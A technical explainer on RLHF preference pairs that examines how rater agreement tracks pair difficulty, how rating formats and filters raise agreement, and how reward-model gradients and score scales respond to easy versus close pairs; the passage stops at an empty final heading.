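# Easy, high-agreement preference pairs and how much training signal they carry

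## How preference pairs train a reward model, and what rater agreement measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a preference pair. Developers collect thousands of pairs and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score and learns to score preferred responses higher. They then train the language model that writes the responses, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly.

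The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as writing a clear summary or striking the right tone. It also relies on the fact that judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing the better one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert makes this difference central to the case for collecting preference data.

Preference labels can't be checked directly because there is no answer key, so projects that collect pairs often report how well their raters agree. High agreement doesn't by itself show that the pairs are useful for training, though it is natural to read it as a sign of good data.

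### One pair, from prompt to policy

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a bride-to-be dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is hard to organize. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and giving offense. The researchers considered A slightly inaccurate, since the writer never quite voices doubts about trying on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow to convey the post. Of seven raters, four chose A and three chose B.

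Most pairs in the project got a label from only one rater, because the researchers wanted as many labeled pairs as their budget allowed. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the training loss used only which summary won. According to Lambert, almost everyone still reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model from a language model that could already summarize, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. In training, the model scores both summaries in a pair. The difference between the two scores is the model margin, and each training step adjusts the model's parameters to shift that margin in favor of the summary the rater chose. The full dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

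In the last step, the policy writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

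### From choices to scores

A statistical model has to link the raters' choices to the scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has an underlying reward r\*(x, y) that nobody observes. The difference in this reward between two responses is their true margin. The probability p that a rater picks response A over response B, the choice probability, is then

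p = σ(r\*(x, A) − r\*(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A true margin of 0 gives p = 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Conversely, the true margin is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

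The true margin measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the clean copy, so p is close to 1 and the true margin is large, although the difference hardly matters to anyone. Two sharply different pieces of medical advice may have a true margin near zero if raters split over them. In what follows, an easy pair has a large true margin, so nearly all raters choose the same response, and a close pair has a small true margin, so raters often disagree.

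Training fits the reward model's scores r to the labels. For a pair with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

or minus log sigmoid of the model margin. A model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. The loss falls to 0.13 at a model margin of 2 in favor of the chosen response and to 0.02 at a margin of 4. If the model has the pair the wrong way round by 2, the loss is 2.13.

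Suppose many raters label the same pair and a fraction p of them choose A. The average loss over their labels is lowest when σ(model margin) = p, meaning the model margin equals the true margin. A split vote is therefore useful in training because it pulls the two scores together, which is correct if people find the responses about equally good. With only one label per pair, the data doesn't show the split, and the model has to learn from many similar pairs that the scores should be close.

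Some methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of them, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs. DPO uses the same loss, but it scores a response by subtracting the response's log-probability under a frozen reference model from its log-probability under the policy, then multiplying the difference by a constant.

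The Bradley-Terry model is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, lists among the model's limits that it doesn't allow ties, assumes transitive preferences (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), and reduces all of a response's qualities to one number. The wedding-dress pair illustrates the last limit, since raters had to weigh accuracy against coverage and could reasonably weigh them differently. But the relation between agreement and difficulty requires only that p move away from one half as the true margin grows.

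### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Agreement here means how often two raters who judge the same pair of responses pick the same one. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* defines raw (or observed) agreement as the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, the usual practice is to calculate the share of pairs of raters that agree. The seven raters of the wedding-dress summaries form 21 pairs, nine of which agree, so raw agreement on that item is 43%.

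Raw agreement has a well-known flaw, which is that some of it comes from luck. Two people who toss coins between two options agree half the time. If one label is much more common than the other, luck does even better: Artstein and Poesio describe a case in which 95% of items belong to one category, so that raters labeling at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, and an observed 90% would be worse than chance. Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. With A_o for observed agreement and A_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

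(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The best-known coefficients, S, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, share this formula and differ in how they estimate A_e. S treats all labels as equally likely, pi uses the raters' pooled label frequencies, and kappa uses each rater's own frequencies.

The choice of coefficient rarely matters for preference pairs. If the project shuffles which response appears first, raters pick the first one about half the time, so A_e is 0.5 under all three coefficients and the corrected figure is 2A_o − 1. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which becomes 0.44 after correction. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a similar raw figure of 73% for an early project on general instruction-following. More recent agreement rates are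 not always higher. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of the comparisons they shared.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how hard the pairs were, so a project with easy pairs will score higher than one with close pairs on kappa, just as it does on raw agreement.

### How much agreement to expect from careful raters

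Take two raters who judge the same pair independently, each with probability p of choosing A. Both choose A with probability p × p. Both choose B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The agreement to expect is the sum:

expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

| Choice probability p | True margin | Expected raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
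| 0.65 | 0.62 | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 96.1% | 0.92 |

Agreement between two raters rises slowly at first as the majority favoring one response grows. When three in four raters favor the same response, which most people would call a clear preference, two raters still disagree more than a third of the time. The agreement rates that early projects reported, in the low 70s percent, require a majority of about five to one on a typical pair.

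Even perfectly careful raters agree only about half the time on an evenly matched pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reprints two examples from the Reddit summaries. In one, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the United States, and the vote is 11 to 11. In the other, a garbled summary about dating a married man is paired with a readable one, and the readable one gets all 22 votes. Nothing suggests that the raters took less care over the road trip pair. Its two summaries are about equally good, so more care would not have produced a consensus.

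Raters can also split evenly when each of them is certain. If half always favor brevity and half always favor detail, p for a randomly chosen rater is 0.5 and expected agreement is 50%, the same as if every rater had tossed a coin. Raw agreement on one pair therefore can't distinguish firm but opposing preferences from random choices.

Carelessness lowers agreement mostly on easy pairs. Suppose raters make errors on 10% of labels, where an error is a label that differs from what the rater would choose on careful reflection. Expected agreement then drops from 96% to 79% on a pair with p = 0.98, but stays at 50% on a pair with p = 0.5. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which formally analyzes how to monitor annotators, similarly finds that when most comparisons are close calls, high-effort and low-effort annotators produce statistically similar labels, and telling the annotators apart takes many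 audited samples.

The formula applies only when raters judge independently. Researchers on the Reddit project reached about 95% agreement after discussing comparisons with each other, but this figure cannot be converted back into a choice probability because their judgments were no longer independent.

A dataset's agreement rate is an average over its pairs, so very different datasets can have the same rate. Agreement would be 72% if each rater had an 83% chance of picking the more popular response in every pair, or if raters were unanimous on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority label of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 78% in the first case and not at all in the second, so a good part of the disagreement was probably over pairs with a real majority view.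 This inference is rough because it assumes that researchers and labelers had the same choice probabilities.

### The argument against prizing agreement

If agreement depends on how far apart the two responses are, a project can raise its agreement figure by choosing responses that are further apart. Gooding and Mansoor warned early on that aiming for maximum agreement may leave a dataset full of comparisons that offer only "superficial learning opportunities." Zhao similarly argues that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle ones about truthfulness, although pairs that are too similar produce noisy and expensive labels.

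1. Agreement rises when pairs are easier.
2. Easy pairs add little to what a reward model knows.
3. Many ways of raising agreement work by making pairs easier.

Therefore, higher agreement can come with less training signal.

Premise 1 is close to a theorem, because expected agreement grows as p moves away from one half, and p moves away from one half as the true margin grows. Data from *ReFigBench* fit this pattern, with an automated judge in place of one of the raters. The judge matched human choices about half the time when its two scores were within two points of each other, and 87% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

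Premise 3 is about what many, but not all, projects do in practice. Clearer instructions or better-trained raters can reduce rater error, which raises agreement without changing the pairs.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which is also the least secure of the three. The algebra partly supports it. The product p(1 − p), which sets the rate of disagreement, also appears in the Fisher information, a measure of how much a label should narrow the estimate of a model's parameters, and it shrinks toward zero as pairs get easier. The loss is also nearly flat once the model margin is large, so a pair that the model already gets right with confidence has a small gradient and barely changes the model. But this second point concerns predictable pairs, those whose label the current model already predicts with confidence, and a pair that is easy for people may not be predictable for a model. The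 reward models of Stiennon and colleagues began training with a randomly initialized output layer, so at that stage they had no basis for predicting the raters' choice on any pair, even those on which every rater agreed.

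## How the choice of pairs and the rating format raise agreement

Agreement can rise for two reasons. In a consistency gain, raters judge the same pairs more consistently, perhaps because their instructions have improved. In a composition gain, the project shows raters easier pairs, on which the same people would have agreed more all along. An agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. If half the pairs in a dataset are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and half are easy (p = 0.98), expected agreement is 73%. If the share of easy pairs rises to 80%, expected agreement rises to 87%, even though no rater has become more careful.

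If premise 1 is right, a project that wants composition gains can always get them. Under premise 3, common ways of collecting data produce these gains whether or not anyone intends it.

### The same raters on close and easy pairs

In an early project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often they agreed with one another on different kinds of comparisons. They agreed about 65% of the time on two varied samples from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning, 73% on two summaries from a model trained only to imitate human ones, and about 80% when a sample from an imitation-trained model was compared with the human-written summary. If all pairs of one kind were equally hard, these rates would correspond to choice probabilities of 0.77, 0.84 and 0.89. The judges came from the same small group of researchers throughout, so the differences are mostly due to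 the kinds of pairs compared. The hired labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, but this range is harder to interpret because it runs from the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to the most proficient on the easiest.

The project's first reward model was trained on 5,404 comparisons between a human-written summary and a model-written one, and 5,386 between two summaries from the same model. A different ratio would have produced a different agreement rate, although nobody chose this one to influence agreement.

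In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters had to choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a level that also covered "unsure"). On held-out pairs, the reward model for helpfulness matched the rater's choice 80.7% of the time at the strongest level, then 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% at the weaker ones. These figures measure the model's accuracy, not agreement between raters, and a weak model could produce the low ones. But disagreement between raters would also limit accuracy, because no model can match a single rater's label much more than half the time when raters are split on a pair. *Llama 2* also reports, without figures, that raters agreed more when the responses were more distinct.

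Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using better chat models to write the responses over time. The share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly better or unsure grew sharply, while the share marked significantly better fell. A project that improves its models this way can expect its agreement rate to fall even if its raters are just as good, because two strong responses are harder to tell apart than a strong one and a weak one.

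The clearest evidence for premise 1 comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study of long research reports written by six AI systems. Five experts read sets of three reports on the same question and ranked each set with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took them 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings yielded 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. The researchers then recalculated agreement for subsets of the six systems.

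| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% |

The labels are the same in every row and only the selection of pairs differs, so the 18-point rise from the first row to the last is a composition gain by construction. Its exact size is uncertain. Six systems form 15 possible matchups, so if the researchers sampled them evenly, each matchup has only about 40 pairs and its agreement rate could easily be off by ten points. Still, the rise is in the same direction as in the Reddit data, and it is a reason not to compare agreement rates between projects. Hwang and colleagues list other benchmarks of this kind with agreement of 68% and 84%, both of which compared three systems rather than six.

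### Forced choices, ties and skipped pairs

In a forced-choice format, raters must pick a winner even when they see no difference. Every pair stays in the dataset, and nearly random choices on close pairs lower agreement. Allowing ties can raise or lower agreement, depending on how the project handles them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports agreement with and without ties for 58 expert raters, who compared six models' answers to a fixed set of 80 questions. On the opening questions, raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because raters who answer at random agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. After correcting for chance, agreement still rises, from 0.45 to 0.62. Excluding ties also reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479. If raters had been forced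 to choose in the missing third and had chosen at random, agreement over all 721 would have been about 71%. The same raters with the same opinions could therefore produce a reported agreement of 63%, 71% or 81%, depending on how ties are handled.

*ReFigBench* shows a similar gap. Its automated judge agreed with human annotators on 72.4% of the comparisons in which the human picked a winner, but on only 51% to 53% when ties counted as a third answer.

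A more generous rule treats a tie as compatible with any answer. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two language models judged simulated interviews, and this rule raised their agreement on one comparison from 30.5% to 86.5%. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one judgment was a tie and the other a win. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit could add at most 22.5 points, even if it applied to every remaining pair, so the higher figure seems to reflect full credit.

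Dropping ties makes a dataset easier because raters mostly call ties on close pairs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For a typical matchup of two well-sampled models, 11.4% of votes were ties. The typical tie rate was 21.1% when the models were nearly even, with each winning 40% to 60% of the decisive votes. These rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how close any one pair of responses was, but if ties are more common in even matchups, they are probably more common on close pairs too.

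Tied pairs can still contain differences that raters would detect if pressed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a language model judge 7,000 pairs twice, once by scoring each response separately and once by comparing the two directly. The separate scores took only about 20 distinct values and tied on 59.8% of pairs, whereas direct comparison tied on 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference answer had a winner, direct comparison identified that winner 78.5% of the time, so the ties came largely from the coarse scale. People may use a tie button differently, and their use of it also varies from rater to rater. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, one rater never called a tie and another called one on 25.7% of pairs.

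Counting a tie as half a vote for each side avoids losing pairs but biases the estimates. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who declared no preference whenever a difference was below a threshold. The estimates became more precise but understated the real differences.

A skip button works like offering a tie option and then dropping every tie. It can still be useful, for example to let experts pass over material outside their field. When Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers to check whether citations supported claims, they allowed skipping but told them to avoid it where possible, because otherwise the results would favor simpler items.

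### Dropping pairs without a consensus

Some projects have several people label each pair, then keep only the pairs on which they all agree. By definition, the original raters then agree on 100% of the remaining pairs, however skilled they are.

Keeping only the pairs on which three raters agree selects strongly for easy pairs. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response, three independent raters are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 94% for an easy pair with p = 0.98 and 25% for an evenly matched one. In a dataset that is half easy and half evenly matched, this filter raises the share of easy pairs to 79%. Two new raters would agree on about 86% of the remaining pairs, up from 73% before the filter. The other 21% are evenly matched pairs on which the three raters agreed by chance. Their labels look as reliable as the others, although a fourth rater would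 be equally likely to agree or disagree with them.

How much data a consensus rule discards depends on the task. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for reward models that handle text, images, audio and video, with three annotators for every item. They removed 23% of items because the criteria for judging them were invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. A consensus rule would discard half of MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, because *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts who judged each item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

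Leaving out disputed pairs can make sense for a benchmark, since a test question with a disputed answer is of limited use. Training data doesn't need undisputed labels, because split votes are useful there too. Gooding and Mansoor selected high-agreement comparisons to see how a reward model trained on them would differ from one trained on a mixture.

### Strength scales

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response doesn't by itself remove any pairs. If they must still pick a side, as Meta's raters did, agreement on the winner covers the same pairs as under a plain forced choice. The strength ratings add information, but they also make it easy to filter pairs. A project can report agreement only for pairs marked "significantly better," or train only on those, and either choice will make its data look better.

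Stiennon and colleagues used their nine-point confidence scale to filter labels only in the validation set they used to choose between reward models. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time, compared with about 73% across the training data, and kept only the labels above it. This made the validation labels more reliable without making any labeler more consistent.

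A finer scale can also lower agreement. If one rater calls a response "better" and another calls the same response "slightly better", they disagree when the project requires identical answers but agree when it counts only which response won. An agreement rate from a graded scale means little unless the reader knows which rule the project used.

### Keeping the best and worst of N responses

The methods above select pairs after people have judged them. Developers can also widen the quality gap between responses beforehand by sampling several responses to a prompt and pairing the best with the worst. If quality is normally distributed, they can calculate how much wider the gap becomes.

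If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two independently drawn responses has a standard deviation of √2 and an average size of 2/√π, or about 1.13. With four responses, the best is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is equally far below it, so the expected gap between them is 2.06. With eight responses, the expected gap is 2.85. The table also shows a milder rule, which pairs the best response with a random one of the others. The last column gives the expected agreement on a pair whose gap equals the average gap between best and worst, if one standard deviation of quality equals one unit of true reward.

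| Responses sampled (N) | Gap, best vs. worst | Gap, best vs. random other | Agreement, best vs. worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 63% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 80% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.63 | 90% |

The unit is an assumption, but it is realistic for the Reddit summaries, where researchers agreed about 65% of the time on two samples from one policy. On that scale, with the same raters and policy, comparing the best and worst of four responses instead of just two responses raises agreement as much as replacing one of the samples with a human-written summary did.

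Eight responses can form 28 pairs, but the rule keeps only the one with the widest gap, which leaves out the middle of the range. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze this as a trade-off. A larger N widens the margins, which helps a reward model learn from few labels, but it makes comparisons among middling responses scarce. They recommend a large N when labels are the bottleneck and a small N when generating responses is. Their theory assumes that whoever picks the best response is never wrong, so it doesn't count fewer rater errors as a benefit of a wide gap.

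In practice, a reward model often selects the pairs. A pair selected because the model scored its two responses far apart is predictable for that model, whether or not people find it easy.

### When clearer instructions raise agreement

Premise 3 doesn't cover every gain in agreement. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) revised the annotation instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models that judge responses about images, over several pilot rounds. Early annotators had flagged ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't make it clear. The new instructions were to focus on major errors and omissions. "Non-disagreement" on which response was better then rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

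This looks like a gain in consistency, but the paper doesn't state that annotators judged the same pairs before and after. If the later pilots happened to contain easier pairs, that explains some of the rise. It is less likely to explain all of it, because annotators also judged the correctness of each response separately, and unanimous agreement on those judgments rose from 0.61 to 0.75. A wider gap between the two responses in a pair wouldn't directly make either one easier to judge alone, though a batch of more clear-cut responses could have raised both figures.

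Even on identical pairs, the gain in agreement would have meant losing information about small differences. Annotators who ignore minor flaws agree more partly because they are answering a coarser question. Under the new instructions, they would rate two responses that differ only in small ways as about equal, and if non-disagreement counts a tie as compatible with either choice, extra ties alone would raise it. The coarser question may well be the right one for a benchmark about correctness, but a project that wants its reward model to learn fine distinctions would lose some of what it set out to collect.

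Yasunaga and colleagues also filtered their pairs after annotation, dropping those on which three annotators gave three different answers and those the majority called a tie. A finished dataset can thus reflect both better instructions and an easier set of pairs.

### Comparing formats on identical pairs

To separate the two kinds of gain, a project needs to fix its set of pairs before anyone rates them, have raters judge that set under both formats, and count every pair that the new format drops. Write A_old and A_new for agreement under the two formats, "all" for the full set and "kept" for the pairs that remain under the new one. Then

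A_new(kept) − A_old(all) = [A_new(kept) − A_old(kept)] + [A_old(kept) − A_old(all)].

A skip button can raise agreement because raters agree more often on the same pairs (the consistency gain) or because the pairs they keep already had higher agreement (the composition gain). Suppose raters agree on 72% of 1,000 pairs under forced choice. With a skip button, they skip 300 pairs and agree on 82% of the other 700, a gain of ten points. If forced-choice agreement on those 700 pairs was already 80%, eight of the ten points are composition and two are consistency. The forced-choice raters should be different people from those who decide what to skip, since otherwise their chance disagreements could influence which pairs remain.

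Adding a question can raise agreement without dropping any pairs. For *SAM Audio* (2025), evaluators rated two audio outputs side by side and stated which they preferred. They agreed more than evaluators who gave only ratings or only preferences. However, each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a preference alone.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts also agreed more when they compared items directly than when they rated each one separately. The researchers derived a ranking from each expert's answers and measured its correlation with the group's consensus ranking, with 1 meaning the same order. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for direct comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for separate ratings. These figures describe whole rankings, so they can't be split into the two brackets above. Part of the difference may come from how the experts used the rating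 scale, since one gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81%.

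## Why the training update shrinks once the model predicts a pair

Composition gains reduce training signal only if premise 2 holds, that is, if a reward model learns little from easy pairs. A common defense of this premise is based on the size of the training update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the gradient of the standard loss as "a form of implicit hard-example mining," because it vanishes as the model becomes confident. This is correct for predictable pairs, but not every easy pair is predictable.

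### The derivative of the loss

Write d for the model margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss on a pair is −log σ(d), and the derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so

derivative of the loss with respect to d = −(1 − σ(d)).

Training moves the model against the derivative of the loss, so each label pushes the margin d up by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model had given to the opposite choice.

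| Model margin d | Probability the model gave the rater's choice | Push on the margin, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At a margin of 5, the gradient is about 1/75 as large as when the two scores are equal. The largest gradients come from pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Pairs with similar scores produce only about half the maximum, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* places the largest gradients there.

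How far the parameters move also depends on how differently the model represents the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derived this second factor. The last layer of a reward model converts a list of numbers that represents the response, its features h, into a score w·h + b. For the weights w, the gradient is exactly

−(1 − σ(d)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected).

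If the model represents two responses almost identically, the label barely changes these weights, even when the ranking is wrong. For the rest of the network, the derivation gives only an upper bound of the same form. Measurements agreed with it, since among pairs with nearly equal margins, gradients grew with the distance between the two responses' features.

Two equally easy pairs can therefore produce very different updates. Raters would agree that a refusal is better than a harmful answer, and that a working program is better than a copy with one fatal bug. But the model represents the refusal and the harmful answer very differently, and the two programs almost identically. If the features are three times as far apart in the first pair, that pair produces a larger update when the model ranks it correctly at a margin of 1 (3 × 0.27 = 0.81) than the programs do when the model ranks them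 wrongly at a margin of −1 (0.73). Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's loss to offset the distance. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% with one base model and from 71.7% to 76.9% with another on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher.

### Easy for raters, predictable for the model

Neither factor includes the true margin, so a pair can be easy or close for raters whether or not the model is confident about it. In the table, p is 0.98 for an easy pair and 0.5 for a close one. "Up" means toward response A, which raters favor in the easy pairs and which the model predicts they will favor wherever it is confident.

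| Pair | Model margin | Push from a single label | Average push over many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, model confident | 3 | 0.05 up (98% of labels) or 0.95 down (2%) | 0.03 up |
| Easy, model undecided | 0 | 0.50 up (98%) or 0.50 down (2%) | 0.48 up |
| Close, model confident | 3 | 0.05 up (50%) or 0.95 down (50%) | 0.45 down |
| Close, model undecided | 0 | 0.50 up (50%) or 0.50 down (50%) | 0 |

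Premise 2 fits the first row well but fails in the second, where the model has an easy pair the wrong way round, at a margin of −3. The average push there rises to 0.93, the largest in the table. Nearly every rater would supply a label that corrects the mistake, so these large updates are also trustworthy.

The third row is common in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard reward models score the responses in disputed pairs about as far apart as those in pairs annotators agree on. On MultiPref, one large public reward model gave its preferred response an average win probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most of them called a tie. A developer who selects pairs with large model margins, expecting them to be easy for people, will also collect many that people don't find easy.

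Rater errors do the most damage when the model is confident and right. On an easy pair with a margin of 3, a mistaken label pushes the margin down by 0.95, 20 times as much as a correct label pushes it up. This ratio is e^d, where d is the margin, so it grows quickly as the margin increases. If raters err on 10% of labels, the better response in an easy pair wins 88% of the time instead of 98%, and the margin that best fits the labels drops from 3.9 to 2.0.

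In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how many large updates come from bad labels. They trained ten reward models on the same public set of rated conversations, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest.

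GPT-4 makes mistakes, but it would agree with about half the labels if the pairs were evenly matched. Agreement as low as 16% suggests that most of these pairs had a clear favorite and that the rater chose the other response, by mistake or because of an unusual taste. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels on the lowest fifth of the training data, reward models trained on those pairs improved. A negative margin produces a push above 0.5, so selecting pairs for large updates would have included many of these labels.

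### Large updates that cancel

The averages in the table follow from a short calculation. A rater picks A with probability p, which pushes the margin up by 1 − σ(d), and picks B with probability 1 − p, which pushes it down by σ(d). The average push is

p(1 − σ(d)) − (1 − p)σ(d) = p − σ(d).

The average update is zero when the model's probability equals p, the raters' choice probability. If this holds for every pair, neither easy nor close pairs move the model on average. Individual labels still move it, and the average size of their updates, ignoring direction, is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 for an evenly matched pair and 0.04 for an easy one.

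The expression 2p(1 − p) is also the rate at which two raters disagree, so for a calibrated model, pairs with more disagreement produce larger updates by definition. Someone who logged gradient sizes late in training could see close pairs producing updates about 13 times as large as those from easy pairs. They could wrongly conclude that the model was learning mostly from the close pairs, when the updates from those pairs were canceling out.

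Suppose a model is undecided on two pairs, one easy and one evenly matched, and 100 raters label each. While the model's scores stay fixed, each of the 200 labels pushes by 0.5. On the easy pair, 98 labels push toward one response and two toward the other, for a net push of 48 that teaches the model which response people prefer. On the evenly matched pair, the expected net push is zero, and chance typically leaves it about 5 away in either direction, which doesn't reflect a real preference.

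Close pairs still help keep a model calibrated. When the model's margins drift slightly from the true ones, training on labels for close pairs corrects them more strongly than training on labels for easy pairs. Fisher information measures this difference.

### Unanimous labels inflate the scores

When every label on a pair favors the same response, no opposing labels offset the training update. The update shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples of labels are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement.

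Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The estimated margin between the first two responses ends up close to its true value of 1. But training on the single label drives the margin between the first and third to infinity, and with probability 0.27 it does so in the wrong direction, making the third response look best.

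Margins grow slowly in practice. If each label moved the margin by a tenth of the push, it would take about 220 labels to go from 0 to 3 and another 1,300 to go from 3 to 5. But a reward model's parameters affect its scores on many pairs at once, so thousands of easy pairs can together increase the scale of all its scores.

Doubling every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but if the model already ranks every pair as its label does, doubling always lowers the loss. At a margin of 3, for example, the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.002. Training on easy pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by inflating the scores, without teaching the model anything new about which responses are better. Close pairs limit this inflation, so a project that drops them removes that limit. If the model has the correct margin for a pair with p = 0.65, doubling the scores raises its predicted probability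 to 0.78, and training on the raters' split labels pushes it back down.

The scale of the reward scores matters when developers train the policy, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the original model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the margin is infinite, the best policy never produces the losing response, however heavy the penalty. They add that real reward models usually don't fit the labels completely, which keeps scores finite, and that DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls predicted probabilities that converge to 1 a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a loss term that limits the margins.

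In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on the raters' vote shares and another of the same kind on the majority's choice alone. Majority labels produced larger margins. The two models were about equally good at picking the best of several responses, which depends only on ranking. In reinforcement learning, where the size of the scores also matters, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon deteriorated. Score inflation would produce this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation. A policy trained with a different design of reward model also deteriorated, even though that model was trained on vote shares.

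### Soft labels and margin terms

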